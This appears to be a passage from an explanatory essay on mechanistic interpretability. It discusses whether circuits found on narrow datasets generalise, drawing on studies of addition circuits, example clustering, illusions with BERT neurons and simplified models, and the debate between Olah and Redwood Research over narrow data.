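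Addition shows why one-way transfer is hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. Containment predicts this if the model has one procedure for adding and a sum of two numbers needs fewer steps. But the model might have two procedures that share parts, such as those that read the numbers and write the answer. The circuit for three numbers could then include enough of the shared parts to work on sums of two.

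Counting shared edges can't settle this, because each circuit consisted of the top 5% of the model's edges. All circuits for one model were therefore the same size, and none could be a smaller part of another. If a narrow mechanism needs only 3% of the model's edges, the method still includes another 2% that matter less.

A better test would be to run the model on sums of two numbers using only the edges that the two circuits share. We know that each complete circuit can do these sums. If the shared edges are enough, the narrow circuit's essential parts lie inside the broad one. If they aren't, each circuit also needs some of its own edges, which suggests two partly overlapping routes.

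Even if the shared edges were enough, they might carry different computations in the two variants. To check, researchers could look for a component that holds the running total in "10 + 30 + 20 =", which is 40 after the first two numbers. They could then copy that value into the same component in "10 + 50 =". If the model uses one procedure for both variants, the answer should change from 60 to 40.

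The number of circuits a task seems to have also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* divides addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 subtasks by how many digits each of the two numbers has. It ranks the model's edges by importance for each subtask and groups subtasks whose rankings correlate above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 fall into one group. With 0.6 there are about five groups, and as the threshold approaches 1, every subtask is in its own group.

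These groups correspond to differences in behaviour. Sums with the longer number first fall into a different group at 0.6 from sums with the longer number second, and swapping the numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A fully general procedure for addition would not depend on the order. The subtasks may still share a core, since no two seem to rely on entirely separate components.

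### Why more varied data may not help

A circuit found on a wider mixture of data may combine several mechanisms, so widening the data is not a sure remedy for narrowness. This happened when Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, and it was not visible in the faithfulness scores. The mixed circuit scored 0.70 on entity binding, higher than the 0.60 of the circuit they found using entity binding alone. Across all the task pairs, models and search methods they tried, 88–99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of the two single-task circuits.

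This happens because the search averages each edge's importance over all examples. Suppose one edge has an importance of 1 on addition and 0 on entity binding, while another has 0.3 on both. In an equal mix their averages are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first edge ranks higher even though it doesn't matter on half the examples. If addition makes up only 5% of the mix, the first edge's average falls to 0.05, and the search will probably leave it out of the circuit. A mechanism for near matches such as "kitten" could be left out for the same reason if such matches are rare in the data.

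Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before searching for circuits:

1. For each example, score every edge and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
2. Group examples that depend on similar sets of edges, using a standard clustering method.
3. Find a separate circuit for each group, then test it on examples from all the groups.

This worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of indirect object sentences and repeated sequences produced seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. Since two tasks produced seven groups, a separate group needn't mean a separate mechanism, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses.

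Within a single task, the method did best on the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit had transferred. It put 87–100% of the examples into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. For four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method is therefore least reliable for one-way pairs, where containment is most plausible.

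Grouping by edges is also limited because a single general mechanism may use somewhat different edges for different inputs, and two mechanisms may share many edges. Researchers still have to find out what the components compute.

### The case against narrow data

Researchers disagree about whether to study real language models on narrow datasets. Olah argues for a "global story" of a mechanism over an "on-distribution story", and illustrates the difference with proteins that compete to bind to the same target. The global story gives how strongly each protein binds and the rule that a much stronger binder displaces a weaker one. The on-distribution story lists which proteins block which others in practice.

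Both stories fit the usual conditions, but only the global one predicts what happens when proteins occur in an unusual combination. Someone who has the global story and knows which proteins normally occur together can work out the local one, but not the reverse. Containment has the same asymmetry, because the general function f determines the narrow function g on S, but g does not determine f outside S. This matters to Olah because he wants to know whether models will be safe in situations unlike those already tested.

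Olah's concern comes partly from experience. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and immediately saw patterns that suggested partial explanations. When Olah returned to the full range of training text, those explanations no longer held, because the components also did other things, which were often their main role. Olah calls the investigation very casual, but worries far more about having been misled than about having missed something.

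The anecdote doesn't show whether the components were polysemantic or did something more general than Olah had supposed. Later work suggests that both are possible. Some of the components may have been doing arithmetic where nobody expected it, like the addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that also helps with journal citations. Others may have had unrelated roles, as seems to be the case for the successor head that also predicts acronyms.

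*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives a more systematic example. They interpreted neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by finding the sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

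They examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Polysemantic neurons could produce this, but another result suggests a different cause. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern was therefore not evidence that an individual neuron had a special role.

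Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT's activations are arranged. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but they will be different sentences in a different dataset. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Circuit researchers usually have stronger evidence than a set of similar sentences, because they intervene on the model, but the results of an intervention on one dataset can be just as misleading about others.

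Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which the model must close each bracket with one of the right type. They then simplified the vectors whose comparison determines where one head attends, keeping only the few dimensions that varied most. Researchers often inspect such simplified vectors to work out what a head does.

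With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, while the simplified model often gave different answers. The main dimensions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the finer distinctions that the model needed on unfamiliar structures.

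By contrast, when Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested brackets. Someone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

They found a similar problem with an apparent induction head in a larger model trained on Java code. They simplified this head and counted how often the model's predictions stayed the same for words that had already appeared, using only cases the original model had predicted correctly. Predictions stayed the same in 75% of these cases on Java, but in as few as 61% on programming languages the model had not seen in training. A description of the head based on its main dimensions in Java would therefore make its copying look less general than it is. These were small models, and fitting the simplification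 to more varied data might reduce the gap.

### The case for starting with narrow data

The opposing view is that a claim about a dataset is acceptable if it names the dataset. Redwood Research defines the behaviour to be explained as the average of some measurement over a given set of inputs. "These components explain the model's low loss on these sentences" is then a complete claim, and a failure on other sentences does not refute it. Naming the dataset also makes the claim testable by causal scrubbing, which needs a definite set of inputs to draw its swaps from.

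Narrow tasks also make detailed work possible. When Wang and colleagues chose to study indirect objects, most earlier research had either explained simple behaviours in small models or only outlined complicated behaviours in larger ones. The narrow task let them study specific components of a real language model, and later researchers could build on the result even where the original description was too narrow. For example, the account of copy suppression began with heads that Wang and colleagues had found using sentences about Mary and John. Merullo and colleagues used an algorithm first found in GPT-2 small to correct mistakes on a different task in GPT-2 medium.

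Another argument is that we can't understand some components without knowing what text they receive. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer attention-only models as collections of simple rules, in which an earlier token and the current token together make a third token more or less likely to come next. They argued that researchers can read these rules from the weights without running the model.

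A small counterexample shows what this leaves out. Suppose the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter. No earlier letter helps by itself, since A, B, C and D are each followed by T in one string and by F in another. Adding up separate rules for these letters can't solve the task either. But two attention heads can:

- One head attends to B if the string contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D and promotes T for C and F for D.
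- The other head attends to A if the string contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D and promotes F for C and T for D.

The effect of C on each head depends on which other letters are present, because positions compete for attention. Likewise, when the invented cat–kitten head had a multiplier of 50, the attention sink's score determined whether the head responded to "kitten". In a real model, a head that promotes related nouns in news articles might do nothing when the input is code, because it attends to programming keywords instead. A list of its responses to individual nouns would not show this.

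The counterexample refutes the claim about separate rules, but it doesn't rule out a global description. Olah's table of binding strengths already includes competition, and a table of attention scores combined with the softmax formula is a global description of the same kind. Researchers still need real text to find out which tokens compete in practice. Olah accepts that data are useful here, and compares running a model on examples to watching a program run while trying to reverse-engineer it.

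Defenders of narrow data also point out that the standard account of induction heads describes what they do where induction is useful, and that they may do other things elsewhere. Olah replies that induction is the main thing most of them do, but bases this on an informal look at many random examples. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B gives some reason for doubt because it found several uses for almost every head, although it covered all heads and not just induction heads. Still, induction helps on a much wider range of text than sentences about Mary and John, so the two cases differ considerably in degree.

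The two sides agree most about small models trained for a single task. Olah might prefer such a model to a real language model studied on narrow data, because a real model probably has many other mechanisms in the same components that can become active as soon as the text changes. A researcher at Redwood Research largely agreed, and doubted that the exact indirect object task is very important for GPT-2, having seen little like it in many passages of web text. Researchers can test an explanation of a small model on everything the model was trained to do, but they still have to find out whether a language model does the task in the same way.
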